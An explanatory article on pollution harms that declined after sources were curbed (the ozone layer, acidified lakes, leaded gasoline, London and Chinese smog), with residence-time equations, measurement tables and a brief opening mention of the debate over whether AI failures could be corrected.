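# Pollution harms that reversed once their sources stopped, from ozone to leaded gasoline, and whether AI failures could reverse too

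## What does it mean for a pollution harm to reverse?

Pollution harms are injuries to people, wildlife or ecosystems that result from releasing a substance into air, water or soil. Many last, but in several of the largest twentieth-century cases, the harm shrank after governments forced emissions down. In some places this happened within a few years, while in others it will take until after 2050. Four of these cases have long measurement records: the thinning of the ozone layer, the acidification of lakes, lead in people's blood, and smoke in city air.

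Some researchers argue that nobody could correct a serious enough AI failure, so developers would have to succeed on the "first critical try", the first attempt to control a system capable of irrecoverable catastrophe. Pollution bears on this dispute because it offers the best-documented examples of technological harms that people later corrected.

### The four cases

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms to the molecule instead of the usual two. About 90% of it lies in the stratosphere, between roughly 10 and 50 kilometres up, and even there it makes up at most about one molecule in 100,000. This thin scatter is the ozone layer. It absorbs the shorter ultraviolet wavelengths in sunlight, which cause skin cancer and cataracts. Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are synthetic gases that manufacturers put into refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. Rowland (1995), in *Nobel Lecture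 in Chemistry*, explained why they reach the stratosphere at all: visible light does not break them up, rain does not wash them out, and they do not oxidise as most gases do. They drift for decades until some of them rise to 25 or 30 kilometres, where harsh ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine atoms. Each atom then runs through a two-step cycle:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine comes out of the reaction unchanged and destroys more ozone. By Rowland's figure, one atom removes about 100,000 ozone molecules. He and Mario Molina worked this out in the early 1970s, before anyone had measured a CFC in the stratosphere. In 1985 Joe Farman and colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over their station at Halley Bay was falling sharply every spring, a seasonal loss now called the ozone hole. The October average had dropped from 300–320 Dobson units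 in the 1960s to below 200 in 1984. Dobson units measure all the ozone overhead, and the world average is about 300. In September 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that restricts CFCs and other ozone-depleting substances. The UN's World Meteorological Organization (WMO, 2025) reports that the treaty has since ended over 99% of the production and consumption of the substances it controls.

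Acid rain forms when burning coal releases sulphur dioxide, which turns into sulphuric acid in the air and falls in rain and snow, often in another country. Southwest Sweden received most of its acid from Britain, Germany and Poland (Futter, Valinia and colleagues, 2014, *Long-term trends in water chemistry of acid-sensitive Swedish lakes show slow recovery*). Nitrogen oxides from engines and furnaces add nitric acid. Where soil and rock could not neutralise the acid, the pH of lakes fell (lower pH means more acid) and fish died out. Researchers first blamed the acidity and the shortage of dissolved minerals. The first report to point to aluminium, which acid water leaches from soil, as the main poison came in 1977, according to *The legacy from the 50 years of acid rain research* (Rosseland, 2020). Eggs and larvae were often harmed first, so a lake could keep its old fish for years without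 gaining young ones. European governments signed a convention on cross-border air pollution in 1979, and the United States tightened its Clean Air Act in 1990. American sulphur dioxide emissions fell by 94% between 1990 and 2021 (Baldigo, George and Lawrence, 2025, *Fish-assemblage and water-quality recovery with declining acidic deposition in Adirondack mountain streams*).

From 1922, refiners added tetraethyllead, a lead compound, to gasoline to prevent knock, the mistimed burning of fuel in an engine's cylinders. An early warning came in 1924, when dozens of workers at a Standard Oil refinery went to hospital and five died after convulsions. Even so, by the 1970s almost all the world's gasoline contained lead, and exhaust had spread it through air, dust, soil and food. *Era of leaded petrol over, eliminating a major threat* (2021), a statement from the UN Environment Programme, lists heart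 disease and stroke among the results and cites studies suggesting a loss of 5 to 10 IQ points in children. Doctors track exposure through the blood lead level, measured in micrograms per decilitre, which mainly reflects recent intake. The United States began cutting lead in gasoline in the 1970s and banned it from road fuel in 1996. In 2002, 117 countries still used leaded gasoline. Algeria was the last to stop, in July 2021.

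Smoke is the oldest of these problems and the most local. Coal fires, furnaces, power stations and engines fill city air with soot, sulphur dioxide and the fine particles that scientists call PM2.5, which are under 2.5 micrometres across and penetrate deep into the lungs. In December 1952 still, cold weather trapped coal smoke over London and thousands of people died. Parliament passed the Clean Air Act in 1956. China's government began a national campaign against its own urban smog in 2013. (Ozone turns up here too. At ground level it is a pollutant, and a separate problem from the layer in the stratosphere.)

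### Source, stock and damage

Saying that a pollution harm has reversed can mean that emissions stopped, that the amount of pollutant in the environment fell, or that whatever the pollutant damaged returned to its earlier state. These are changes in the source, the stock and the damage. The source is the activity that releases a pollutant, such as burning leaded gasoline. The stock is the amount present at a given time in the air, a lake, the soil or a body. The damage is what the stock does to people, other living things or the ozone layer.

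| Case | Source | Stock | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone layer | Making and using CFCs and related gases | Chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere | Thinner ozone, more ultraviolet light at the ground |
| Acidified lakes | Burning coal and other sulphur-bearing fuels | Acid and sulphate in lake water and soil | Lost fish, altered food webs |
| Leaded gasoline | Burning fuel that contains tetraethyllead | Lead in air, dust, soil and bodies | Heart disease, impaired brain development |
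| Urban smoke | Burning coal, wood and vehicle fuel | Particles and gases in city air | Heart and lung disease, early deaths |

Laws limit pollution at its source. The stock, meaning the pollutant already in the environment, then shrinks at a pace that depends on its residence time, the average time a pollutant stays before something removes or destroys it. The damage may ease as the stock shrinks, ease only later, or never ease.

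In Brooktrout Lake, in the Adirondack Mountains of New York State, all three happened at different times. An 1894 description has the lake swarming with trout, but a survey in the 1980s found no fish. Sulphur emissions fell over the following decades, and by 2005 the water was good enough for trout again, as Drexel University's *Putting the Brook Trout Back in Brooktrout Lake* (2015) recounts, but the trout had not returned. That autumn biologists stocked the lake with 20 adults and 2,000 fingerlings. They then had to establish that the fish were breeding, since any trout they caught might have been a stocked one. Sutherland, Acker and colleagues (2015), in *Brooktrout Lake Case Study*, compared carbon and nitrogen isotopes in the fishes' collagen with those in hatchery feed, and ran genetic tests of ancestry. The evidence of breeding came in 2010, and they describe it as only the initial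 phase in rebuilding the old food web.

Two of the scientists on that project described the speed of recovery differently. Soon after the stocking, Clifford Siegfried said, "Nobody predicted Brooktrout Lake would come around as fast as it has," in the Los Angeles Times' *So Far, Things Going Swimmingly for Trout in N.Y. Lake*. In 2015, Donald Charles told Drexel University that recovery in the region's lakes in general was taking longer than many people had expected. The two statements can both be true, because Siegfried was talking about water that could support fish and Charles was talking about the fish.

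Even after a lake's water recovers, fish that died out there can return only if something brings them back. *Assessing anthropogenic impact on boreal lakes with historical fish species distribution data* reports some chemical recovery by 2010 in every Swedish lake studied, yet only five of the lakes that had lost their roach, a common freshwater fish, had breeding populations again. It reports no known natural route by which roach could recolonise any of them.

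A Wisconsin lake used in a deliberate acidification experiment recovered better. Mattmiller (2000) reports in *Lake study shows persistence of acid rain effects* that researchers hung a curtain across Little Rock Lake in 1984 and acidified one half in steps, from pH 6.1 to 4.7, until 1990. After they stopped, the chemistry recovered fairly quickly, and the biology returned to roughly its former balance several years later. Six years of acid was short enough for adult bass and perch to survive, though their young did not, and this is probably one reason the lake recovered without restocking. Brooktrout had no surviving adults. Rosseland describes the general pattern in fish as hysteresis, which means that a system recovers along a different path from the one it followed as it declined. A given pH may go with healthy fish in a lake that is still acidifying and with none in a lake that is recovering.

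Damage can also diverge from the stock for reasons other than slow biology. The Antarctic ozone hole of 2025 was one of the smallest in decades. Its maximum ozone deficit was 36.7 million tons, against an average of 50.1 million for 1990–2010 (WMO 2026). A year later the hole was the seventh-largest by area in 48 years of monitoring. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA 2026) attributes the change to an unusually powerful polar vortex, the ring of winds that traps cold air over Antarctica and so helps form the clouds on which chlorine becomes destructive. There was no burst of new CFCs, and the stock was still shrinking. Ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have declined by about a third since around 2000, relative to the level before the hole appeared, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.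 Paul Newman, a longtime ozone researcher at NASA, estimated that the 2026 hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger without that decline. The size of the hole in a single year is therefore weak evidence for or against recovery.

"Its earlier state" is also ambiguous. The usual benchmark for the ozone layer is its condition in 1980, before the hole was obvious, but CFCs were already building up by then. CFC-11, one of the main CFCs, has no known natural source, and Rowland puts its concentration in the northern hemisphere at about 170 parts per trillion in 1979, up from 70 in 1971. An ozone layer back at its 1980 level would therefore still contain industrial chlorine. That level is a sensible target for a treaty, but reaching it would not mean a full recovery.

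Swedish authorities chose a stricter baseline for their lakes, the pH in 1860. Nobody was measuring lake pH then, so they reconstruct it with a computer model and count a lake as acidified if its pH is more than 0.4 units below the reconstructed value. A fixed threshold would not work, because many Swedish lakes are naturally acid. Futter and colleagues write that whether the lakes have recovered "depends in part on definition". They say that most have not returned to reference conditions, but that recovery is under way if it means a gradual rise in pH and better conditions for life. They place the lakes on a seven-stage scheme from 1985. At stage five, sulphur deposition returns to its old level. At stage six, the soil rebuilds the calcium and other neutralising minerals that decades of acid stripped out, and by stage seven the lake is back to its pre-industrial state. Most of Sweden's acid-sensitive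 catchments are at stage five or six, and Futter and colleagues doubt that all of them will ever reach stage seven.

### Populations and individuals

A harm can also decline across a population while the people it injured remain injured. Population recovery is a fall in a population's average exposure or damage. Some of that fall may come from individuals recovering, as when a person stops breathing leaded exhaust and eventually has less lead in their blood. But the average will also fall without any individual recovery, as exposed people die and others are born after the pollution stops.

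A population can recover completely from a pollution harm even if none of the people harmed ever get better. Suppose every adult in a town lost five IQ points to lead in childhood, and no child born since the ban has lost any. When the two groups are equal in number, the town's average loss is two and a half points. When the last of the older group dies, it is zero.

Real cases mix the two processes in different proportions. Cleaning a city's air protects people already alive as well as those not yet born, since much of the danger comes from what people breathe that week or that year. A thicker ozone layer lowers the risk of future skin cancers but does not treat tumours that have already formed. At Brooktrout Lake, the original trout died out before the water was fit for them, so the trout that breed there now all descend from fish native to Horn Lake, about eight miles away.

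## How long does a pollutant stay after emissions stop?

Sulphur dioxide leaves the air within days, while some of the CFC-12 that escaped from refrigerators in the 1970s will still be in the atmosphere in 2300. A short equation explains most of the difference. It also shows how fast the amount of a pollutant can fall once emissions stop, so a slower fall is a sign that emissions are continuing.

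### The one-box model

The one-box model treats the atmosphere as a single well-mixed container. (A lake or a body will do as well, with less accuracy.) Let M be the stock in tonnes, E the emissions in tonnes per year, and τ the residence time in years, which atmospheric chemists usually call the lifetime. The model assumes that every molecule runs the same risk of removal at every moment, however long it has already been there. That risk is 1/τ per year, so removal takes out M/τ tonnes a year. A gas with a residence time of 50 years loses about 2% of its stock annually. Over a short interval Δt the stock changes by

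ΔM = E Δt − (M/τ) Δt

Dividing by Δt and letting the interval shrink towards zero gives

dM/dt = E − M/τ

If emissions stay constant for long enough, removal matches them and the stock stops changing. Setting dM/dt to zero gives this steady state, M = Eτ. With emissions of 100 tonnes a year, the stock levels off at 500 tonnes if the gas's lifetime τ is 5 years, and at 10,200 tonnes if it is 102 years.

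If emissions stop altogether, E is zero and dM/dt = −M/τ. Dividing by M and integrating from the moment of the stop gives ln(M/M₀) = −t/τ, where M₀ is the stock at that moment. Therefore

M(t) = M₀e^(−t/τ)

After one residence time, 37% of the stock remains, and after three, 5%. The figures for four of the gases in these cases are as follows.

| Gas | Residence time | Half gone after | Left after 10 years | Left after 50 years | 1% left after |
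|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sulphur dioxide | about 2 days | 1.4 days | none | none | 9 days |
| Methyl chloroform | about 5 years | 3.5 years | 14% | under 0.01% | 23 years |
| CFC-11 | about 52 years | 36 years | 83% | 38% | 240 years |
| CFC-12 | about 102 years | 71 years | 91% | 61% | 470 years |

NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022) puts the residence time of CFC-12 at more than 100 years. About 230 scientists review the evidence on these gases every four years for the members of the Montreal Protocol, and the next full edition is due at the end of 2026.

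Governments rarely stop a source overnight. If they cut emissions to a new constant level E, the solution becomes

M(t) = Eτ + (M₀ − Eτ)e^(−t/τ)

and the stock moves towards Eτ, from above or from below. This matters a good deal for long-lived gases. Suppose that factories start from nothing and emit CFC-12 at a constant rate for 30 years. The stock has then reached only about 25% of its eventual level, because 1 − e^(−30/102) is about 0.25. Halving emissions at that point lowers the eventual level to 50%, which is still twice the present stock, so the gas goes on building up. Emissions have to fall by about three-quarters before the stock falls at all. Thirty years of constant emissions bring methyl chloroform, by contrast, to within 1% of its ceiling, and almost any cut reduces it.

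### What removes each gas

Sulphur dioxide lasts only days in the air because it quickly falls as acid rain or sticks directly to leaves, soil and water. These processes move the sulphur without destroying it, and some of it ends up in lakes.

Rain removes little methyl chloroform, a solvent that factories used to clean metal and electronic parts. The hydroxyl radical (OH), a highly reactive fragment of a water molecule, breaks it down by reacting with its hydrogen atoms. Sunlight produces hydroxyl throughout the lower atmosphere, but hydroxyl is so scarce that a molecule of methyl chloroform survives for about five years on average.

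CFCs contain no hydrogen, so hydroxyl does not break them down, and only ultraviolet light in the stratosphere does. Little air rises that high in any one year, and many of the CFC molecules it carries come back down intact. CFC-12 absorbs ultraviolet more weakly than CFC-11, so it must rise higher before it breaks down, and it lasts about twice as long.

CFCs resist breaking down, which keeps them in the air and also makes them dangerous to ozone. Chlorine gases with residence times under about six months mostly break down in the lower atmosphere, and according to NOAA's 2022 assessment, only small fractions of them reach the stratosphere.

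### Methyl chloroform as a test

A proper test of the equation requires a pollutant with known emissions, one main route out of the air, and a source that stopped fairly cleanly. The solvent methyl chloroform comes closest. Nearly all of it came from factories, and most users let it evaporate soon after they bought it, so little stayed in old equipment. *The Phase-Out of Methyl Chloroform and the Decline in Tropospheric Chlorine*, by Midgley, McCulloch and Simmonds, describes how, from the late 1980s, the chemical industry voluntarily reported its annual production and sales in audited surveys. Governments phased it out during the 1990s.

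Two separate networks measured the decline. One takes a measurement every 20 minutes at each of five sites, and the other, run by NOAA, fills flasks one to four times a month and sends them to a laboratory in Boulder, Colorado (Holmes, Prather and colleagues, 2013, *Future methane, hydroxyl, and their uncertainties*). *The NOAA Ozone Depleting Gas Index* (Montzka, Dutton and Vimont, 2024) lists how much methyl chloroform has contributed each year to ozone-destroying chlorine, in parts per trillion. The right-hand column below starts from the index's value for 2000 and applies the equation with no emissions and a residence time of five years.

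| Year | Measured | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 149 | 149 |
| 2005 | 60 | 55 |
| 2010 | 25 | 20 |
| 2015 | 10 | 7 |
| 2020 | 4 | 3 |
| 2024 | 3 | 1 |

An exponential decay shrinks a stock by the same factor in every equal stretch of time, and the measured value fell by a factor of about 2.5 in each of the four five-year periods. That is a time constant of roughly 5.5 years, slightly longer than the five in the equation. A small continuing leak would explain the difference. If removal takes 20% of the stock a year but the stock falls by only 18%, new emissions are replacing 2% of the stock, or a tenth of the amount removed. Such leaks are easiest to detect near the end, when little of the original stock remains.

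The test is partly circular. Scientists have typically inferred the global amount of hydroxyl from methyl chloroform's rate of change, as Yang, Waugh and Holzer (2018) note, so the five-year figure comes partly from the decline it is used to predict. But the factor did not have to hold steady at 2.5. And in the 1980s, while the gas was still accumulating, researchers had already estimated a residence time of about six years from its rise.

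### Why CFC-11 is falling more slowly

CFC-11 has followed its curve much less closely. Its contribution fell by 17% between 2000 and 2024, according to figures from Montzka and colleagues, but the equation with zero emissions predicts a fall of 37%. CFC-12's contribution fell by 11%, compared with a predicted 21%. Part of the shortfall comes from legal production, which developing countries did not have to end until 2010.

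Emissions have continued since then. CFC-11 fell by about 1.1% a year between 2020 and 2024, but the stratosphere destroys 1.9% a year, so new emissions must still be replacing more than two-fifths of the loss. NOAA's 2022 assessment estimates emissions at about 45,000 tonnes in both 2019 and 2020, give or take 10,000.

Much of this comes from banks, the CFCs that sit in foams, refrigerators and other equipment and leak out slowly. The one-box model can include them. Let B₀ be the size of the bank when production ends, and f the share that leaks each year. The bank then shrinks as B₀e^(−ft), emissions are f times whatever remains in it, and the stock in the air becomes

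M(t) = M₀e^(−t/τ) + B₀ · f/(f − 1/τ) · (e^(−t/τ) − e^(−ft))

Suppose a bank holds 30% as much CFC-11 as the atmosphere and leaks 3% of its contents a year. The amount in the atmosphere would at first fall by about 1% a year, close to the real rate. After 50 years, 52% of it would remain, compared with 38% in the table above.

The size of the real banks is uncertain. Megan Lickley of Georgetown University and her colleagues found that old equipment holds more CFC-11 than earlier assessments had allowed for, according to the University of Maryland's *High Emissions from Feedstocks and Aged Equipment are Delaying Ozone Recovery*. This uncertainty also makes cheating harder to rule out, because a measured excess of CFC-11 may come from an illegal factory or from many old refrigerators. People can still shrink a bank by collecting old refrigerators and destroying the gas inside, which they can't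 do once the CFC-11 has spread through the atmosphere.

Feedstocks, the chemicals that manufacturers use up in making other chemicals, also leak. The Montreal Protocol exempts them. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) trace the exemption to an assumption that only 0.5% of production would escape, which has proved too low.

Some sources cannot stop at all. Methyl bromide, a fumigant, also has large natural sources. Its contribution to ozone-destroying gases over Antarctica fell from 596 parts per trillion in 1999 to 430 in 2014, by which time governments had phased out most uses, and it has hardly moved since. This is what M = Eτ predicts when E falls to a floor above zero. (Exempt fumigation of traded goods still adds a little.)

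### Stocks with several compartments

A single box also fails when a pollutant moves between places that release it at different speeds. Lead passes between blood and bone, and acid and sulphate between a lake and the soil around it. The fast compartment then empties first and the slow one goes on refilling it, so the decline looks like two exponentials added together:

M(t) = Ae^(−t/τ₁) + Be^(−t/τ₂)

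Suppose that 90% of a pollutant stock clears with a time constant of one month and the other 10% with a time constant of 20 years. Six months after the source stops, nine-tenths of the stock is gone, but the remainder takes about 14 years to halve. Anyone who extrapolated from the first few months would expect the problem to be over within the year.

### When the residence time itself changes

Researchers estimate residence times from measurements and models, and revise the estimates over time. *Changes in Atmospheric Constituents and in Radiative Forcing*, part of the 2007 report by the UN climate panel (IPCC), lists 45 years for CFC-11, which would leave 33% of the gas after 50 years. The newer estimate of 52 years would leave 38%.

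Revising τ also changes the estimate of past emissions. Rearranging the equation gives E = dM/dt + M/τ, which is essentially how scientists work out global emissions from measurements of the air. If τ is shorter than they thought, the air has been losing the gas faster, so emissions must have been higher to keep the stock where it is. *Observationally-derived Fractional Release Factors, Ozone Depletion Potentials, and Stratospheric Lifetimes* (Tuffnell, Western and colleagues, 2025) drew this conclusion after examining four of the rarer CFCs and finding that two of them have much shorter lifetimes than previously believed.

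If a pollutant's residence time is shorter than previously thought, it will clear sooner once emissions stop, but factories must have emitted more of it to produce the measured concentrations. Between the 2006 and 2022 assessments, revised residence times, leaking banks and extra emissions together delayed the projected return of stratospheric chlorine and bromine to 1980 levels by 17 years.

### Adding the gases together

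Ozone responds to all of these gases at once. Scientists combine them into equivalent effective stratospheric chlorine, or EESC, which expresses the whole mixture as the amount of chlorine that would do the same damage. In simplified form,

EESC(t) = Σ r (n + αb) X(t − Γ)

The sum runs over the gases. X is a gas's concentration at the ground, and Γ is the time the air has taken to reach the part of the stratosphere in question, about 3 years at middle latitudes and 5.5 over Antarctica. Each molecule carries n chlorine atoms and b bromine atoms. The factor r is the fraction of the gas that has broken up by the time the air arrives, and α is the weight of a bromine atom, which Montzka and colleagues set at 60 to 65 because bromine destroys ozone so much more efficiently than chlorine. (The full calculation uses a spread of arrival times in place of the single Γ.)

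In 2020 the controlled gases in the lower atmosphere carried 2,560 parts per trillion of chlorine and only 13.9 of bromine. But because bromine is weighted so heavily, methyl bromide and the halons (bromine compounds used in fire extinguishers) supplied about a quarter of the Antarctic total. A gas's contribution can also vary by place. CFC-12 contributed 832 parts per trillion over Antarctica in 2024 and 222 at middle latitudes, where the air is younger and the gas has had less time to break down.

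EESC has no single residence time because it adds together gases with different residence times. It falls fastest at first, while the short-lived gases are leaving the atmosphere. Between 1995 and 2005, ignoring the delay in transport, the Antarctic total fell by 296 parts per trillion, and methyl chloroform's contribution fell by 273. In the decade to 2024, the total fell by 247, but methyl chloroform's contribution fell by only 9 because almost none of it was left. CFC-11 and CFC-12 together accounted for 111 of that later decline, and further decline depends increasingly on them.

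The time these gases take to reach the stratosphere also delays recovery. Their weighted total peaked at ground level in 1995, but EESC over Antarctica did not peak until 2001. By the start of 2024, it had fallen from 4,151 parts per trillion to 3,583, a drop of 14%, which is 28% of the way back to the 1980 level.

### A short stay does not guarantee recovery

The times above are for the accumulated pollutant to clear. The damage it caused also takes time to repair, and recovery takes roughly as long as the slower of these two processes.

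Sunlight replenishes ozone quickly, and the Antarctic hole fills in every year after the spring. The chlorine leaves slowly, over decades, and the layer can thicken as it does. A long residence time therefore delays recovery without preventing it.

Smoke and sulphur dioxide leave the air within days, but some of the harm they cause is permanent, such as the deaths in London in 1952 and the loss of Brooktrout Lake's original trout.

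Even a pollutant that leaves the air quickly keeps doing harm while emissions continue. Dichloromethane, a solvent that the Montreal Protocol does not control, lasts only months in the air. At current emissions, it depletes the ozone layer by about 1 Dobson unit, averaged over the globe and the year. According to NOAA's 2022 assessment, ending those emissions should rapidly reverse the loss, but they were still growing when the assessment came out.

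## How fast did the air clear in London and China?

Smoke leaves the air within days, and London's worst smog lasted only five. Ten years later, another smog killed several hundred people because Londoners were still burning coal.

### The Great Smog

On Friday 5 December 1952, high pressure settled over London and the wind dropped. Air near the ground is usually warmer than the air above it, so chimney smoke rises and spreads. That week the lowest air was colder than the layer above it, a condition called a temperature inversion. The colder air was denser, so it stayed near the ground and kept the smoke there. Soot and sulphur dioxide from the coal Londoners burned to keep warm built up in it, along with emissions from factories and power stations.

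In the one-box model, the stock of smoke over a city is Eτ, where τ is the time smoke spends there before the wind carries it away. The smog grew to 30 miles across, according to Smithsonian Magazine. A wind of 4 metres a second crosses that distance in under three and a half hours, but in still air, smoke from Friday's fires could still be there on Monday. The inversion also made the box shallower, so the same amount of smoke was concentrated in less air. Ordinary December coal fires and a few days without wind were therefore enough to cause a disaster.

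Buses stopped running and airports grounded planes. According to National Geographic, the government took the smog for another "pea-souper", the local name for a thick yellow fog, and was slow to respond. The smog dispersed quickly when the weather changed on Tuesday 9 December.

### Why the death toll is 4,000 or 12,000

The official estimate of deaths from the 1952 London fog was about 4,000. Bell and Davis (2001), in *Reassessment of the lethal London fog of 1952*, put the toll at about 12,000. They estimated that pollution had reached 5 to 19 times the standards and guidelines in force when they wrote.

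Most of the difference comes from the dates, because the government attributed no deaths after 20 December to the smog. Deaths in London were still about 50% higher in January 1953 than a year earlier, and 40% higher in February. Between 21 December and the end of February, Greater London had 8,275 more deaths than in the same weeks of the previous winter, which the Ministry of Health blamed on influenza.

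Records from the time make it possible to check that explanation. In a London general practice with about 6,000 patients, 6% caught influenza that winter, and about 0.2% of the practice's influenza cases over two decades were fatal. Greater London had 8.6 million people, so the same rates would give

8,600,000 × 0.06 × 0.002 ≈ 1,000 deaths

A vaccine trial that winter found a similar infection rate among its unvaccinated volunteers. More pessimistic assumptions raise the total only to about 1,400. To explain most of the excess, influenza would have had to be four times as common as the practice recorded and twice as deadly. The ministry counted 5,655 influenza deaths nationwide in the first three months of 1953. Even if all of them had occurred in London, more than 2,600 deaths would remain unexplained.

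This is better evidence against influenza than for the smog. Pollution stayed above normal through January, so ordinary winter smoke may have caused some of the later deaths. The smog may also have weakened people whom influenza then killed. Adding the later excess deaths to the official 4,000 and subtracting the likely influenza deaths gives roughly 11,000. That figure is probably best read as the toll of the whole winter's pollution, which was worst during the five days in December. Neither total includes lasting illness among children who breathed the smog.

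### The Clean Air Act and the smog of 1962

The Clean Air Act became law in July 1956. It allowed smokeless zones, where households could no longer burn ordinary coal in an open grate, and gave residents and businesses time to convert to other fuels. Many had not yet converted when the next severe smog came, from 4 to 7 December 1962. It killed between 300 and 700 people.

That is far fewer than in 1952, and cleaner chimneys are a plausible reason. But the weather also differed, and a comparison of two episodes is weak evidence.

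Smoke kept declining over the following decades. Parliament strengthened the law in 1968, and households replaced coal fires with gas and electric heating. It is hard to say how much the law contributed, because many people would have switched anyway to avoid carrying coal and sweeping out ash. London's air was still unsafe decades later. Between 1987 and 1992, daily deaths rose and fell with black smoke and ground-level ozone, and another smog in December 1991 raised deaths and hospital admissions.

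Severe smogs had been common in London since the second half of the nineteenth century. Over about a hundred years, short episodes of high pollution caused at least one in every 200 deaths in the city, or around 39,000. Each episode ended within days, when the weather changed, but that did not make another less likely. London's recovery took decades because preventing more smogs meant replacing the grates and boilers in a city of more than eight million people.

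### China's 2013 action plan

In January 2013, PM2.5 in Beijing rose above 1,000 micrograms per cubic metre (µg/m³) in the worst hours. The weather was much like London's in 1952, with weak winds and a shallow layer of air near the ground. High humidity made the pollution worse by speeding up the reactions that turn gases into particles. That year the government began to publish live readings from 74 large cities. Their PM2.5 averaged 72 µg/m³ for the year, more than twice the national limit of 35, and only three met the limit, according to Tsinghua University's *When the New National Standards Meet the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026).

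The State Council, China's cabinet, responded with an action plan that required PM2.5 to fall by 2017 by 25% in the Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei region, 20% in the Yangtze River Delta around Shanghai, and 15% in the Pearl River Delta in the south. All three regions beat their targets, with falls of 38%, 27% and 21%, according to Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2019) in *Drivers of improved PM2.5 air quality in China from 2013 to 2017*. They estimated that the national average, weighted by where people live, fell from 61.8 to 42.0 µg/m³ between 2013 and 2017.

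To find out which measures had worked, the researchers combined an emissions inventory with a model of weather and air chemistry, and checked the results against data from 536 monitoring sites.

| Measure | What changed, 2013–2017 | Fall in national PM2.5 (µg/m³) |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter industrial emission standards | Over 95% of coal power stations had equipment to remove sulphur and nitrogen oxides | 6.6 |
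| Boiler upgrades | Over 200,000 small coal boilers closed | 4.4 |
| Closing outdated plants | Steel capacity cut by 200 million tons, cement by 250 million | 2.8 |
| Cleaner household fuels | Gas and electricity replaced coal in 6 million homes in 2017 | 2.2 |
| Stricter vehicle standards | Over 20 million old vehicles taken off the road | 0.7 |
| Closing or refitting small factories | Over 62,000 factories in and near the Beijing region | Little nationally, 1.9 in the region |

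The first two measures account for well over half of the improvement. China could fit filters to large plants or shut them within a few years, which partly explains why its air cleared faster than London's. Household coal, London's old problem, mattered more around Beijing, where cleaner household fuels lowered PM2.5 by 7.0 µg/m³, about three times the national effect.

### How much was due to the weather?

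Fine particles leave the air so quickly that the effect of a windy month can be mistaken for the effect of a policy. PM2.5 around Beijing was much lower in December 2017 than in December 2016, and Zhang and colleagues attribute 70% of that drop to better weather.

Over the full period, months with good and bad weather largely cancel out. Weather accounts for 9% of the national fall between 2013 and 2017, and 16% of the fall around Beijing. In the other two target regions, the weather was less favourable in 2017 than in 2013, so emission cuts there reduced pollution by more than the measured fall. A statistical correction based on monitoring and weather records gives a similar national result, with a decline 12% smaller than the measured one. The agreement is reassuring because the correction does not rely on an emissions inventory, the part of the model most open to error.

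China's air has kept improving since 2017, but more slowly. The national fine-particle average fell by about 9% a year in the plan's first four years. In 2025 it fell by 4.4%, or about 1.3 µg/m³, to 28 µg/m³, according to the State Council of China (2026). Tsinghua University found the same drop across 177 cities after adjusting for weather and removing dust storms, so favorable weather probably did not exaggerate the official improvement. Coarser particles rose by 1.1 µg/m³ that year.

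The newest figures are mixed. Xinhua's *前三季度全国PM2.5平均浓度同比下降3.9%* (2026), from the state news agency, reports a nationwide average of 24.9 µg/m³ for January to September 2026, down 3.9% from the same months of 2025. This average is not comparable with the 28 for 2025 because it leaves out the last months of the year, when heating and still air often bring smog. In Beijing, Tianjin, Hebei and nearby cities, however, PM2.5 rose by 12.1%, to 37.0. These readings aren't corrected for weather, which can account for most of a short-term change in this region, so the rise could reflect higher emissions or a run of stagnant days.

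### Years of life gained, and what remains

The Air Quality Life Index (AQLI), a University of Chicago project, estimates how pollution affects life expectancy. AQLI's *China’s air quality policies have swiftly reduced pollution, improved life expectancy* (2025) estimates that PM2.5 in China fell by 40.8% between 2014 and 2023, and that the average person will live 1.8 years longer if the improvement lasts. The estimated gain for Beijing is 3.7 years.

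The 1.8 years of life expectancy that China is estimated to have gained from cleaner air are projected from exposure, and nobody has observed them. In 2023 China's level was still 5.5 times the World Health Organization's guideline of 5 µg/m³, and AQLI estimates that meeting the guideline would add another 2.2 years. That is about a tenth of a year for each of the 22.5 µg/m³ above the guideline, and the same rate produces the 1.8-year estimate. The calculation assumes long exposure to the cleaner air, so a child born in Beijing today may get the full benefit, but someone who breathed the old air for 60 years probably won't.

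By AQLI's estimates, China has gained 1.8 of a possible 4 years of life expectancy, or 45%. The improvement is smaller in a Chinese assessment. Tian (2026), in *《中国空气质量改善的健康效应评估2026》发布*, reports that average exposure fell by 57.4% between 2013 and 2025, but the health risk to adults from long-term exposure fell by only 27.2%. This is probably partly because the curve linking PM2.5 to deaths usually rises steeply at low concentrations and flattens at high ones, so the first cuts from a very dirty level save fewer lives than later cuts of the same size. Zhang and colleagues' results show a similar pattern. The measures they studied lowered PM2.5 by 29% but reduced the deaths it caused by only 17%, and about 1.98 million people still died from it in 2017.

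If the curve flattens this way, much of the health benefit is still to come. Beijing's average fell below 30 µg/m³ for the first time in 2025, to 27.0, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Records Blue Skies on 95.3% of Days in 2025* (2026). AFP's *China has slashed air pollution, but the 'war' isn't over* reports that the city's average has fallen 69.8% since 2013. But the averages for Beijing and the country as a whole are still more than five times the WHO guideline.

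China tightened its national air standards in 2026 for the first time in 14 years (Caixin, *China Tightens Air Quality Standards for First Time in 14 Years*, 2026). The annual limit for PM2.5 drops from 35 µg/m³ to an interim 30, and then to 25 from 2031, which is still five times the World Health Organization's guideline. The Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air estimates in *China H1 2026 Air quality review* (2026) that about 156,000 fewer people would die each year if every city met the interim limit, and about 300,000 fewer (range 206,000 to 416,000) if every city met the 2031 limit.

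### The warming that the smog had hidden

Cleaning the air also removed some of the pollution's cooling effect on the climate. Sulphur dioxide turns into sulphate particles, which cool the surface by reflecting sunlight and making clouds brighter. By 2019, particles from human activity were lowering the global temperature by about 0.4 °C, offsetting part of the warming from greenhouse gases. Since about 2010, East Asia has cut its sulphur dioxide emissions by about 20 million tonnes a year, or 75%, with most of the cut in China.

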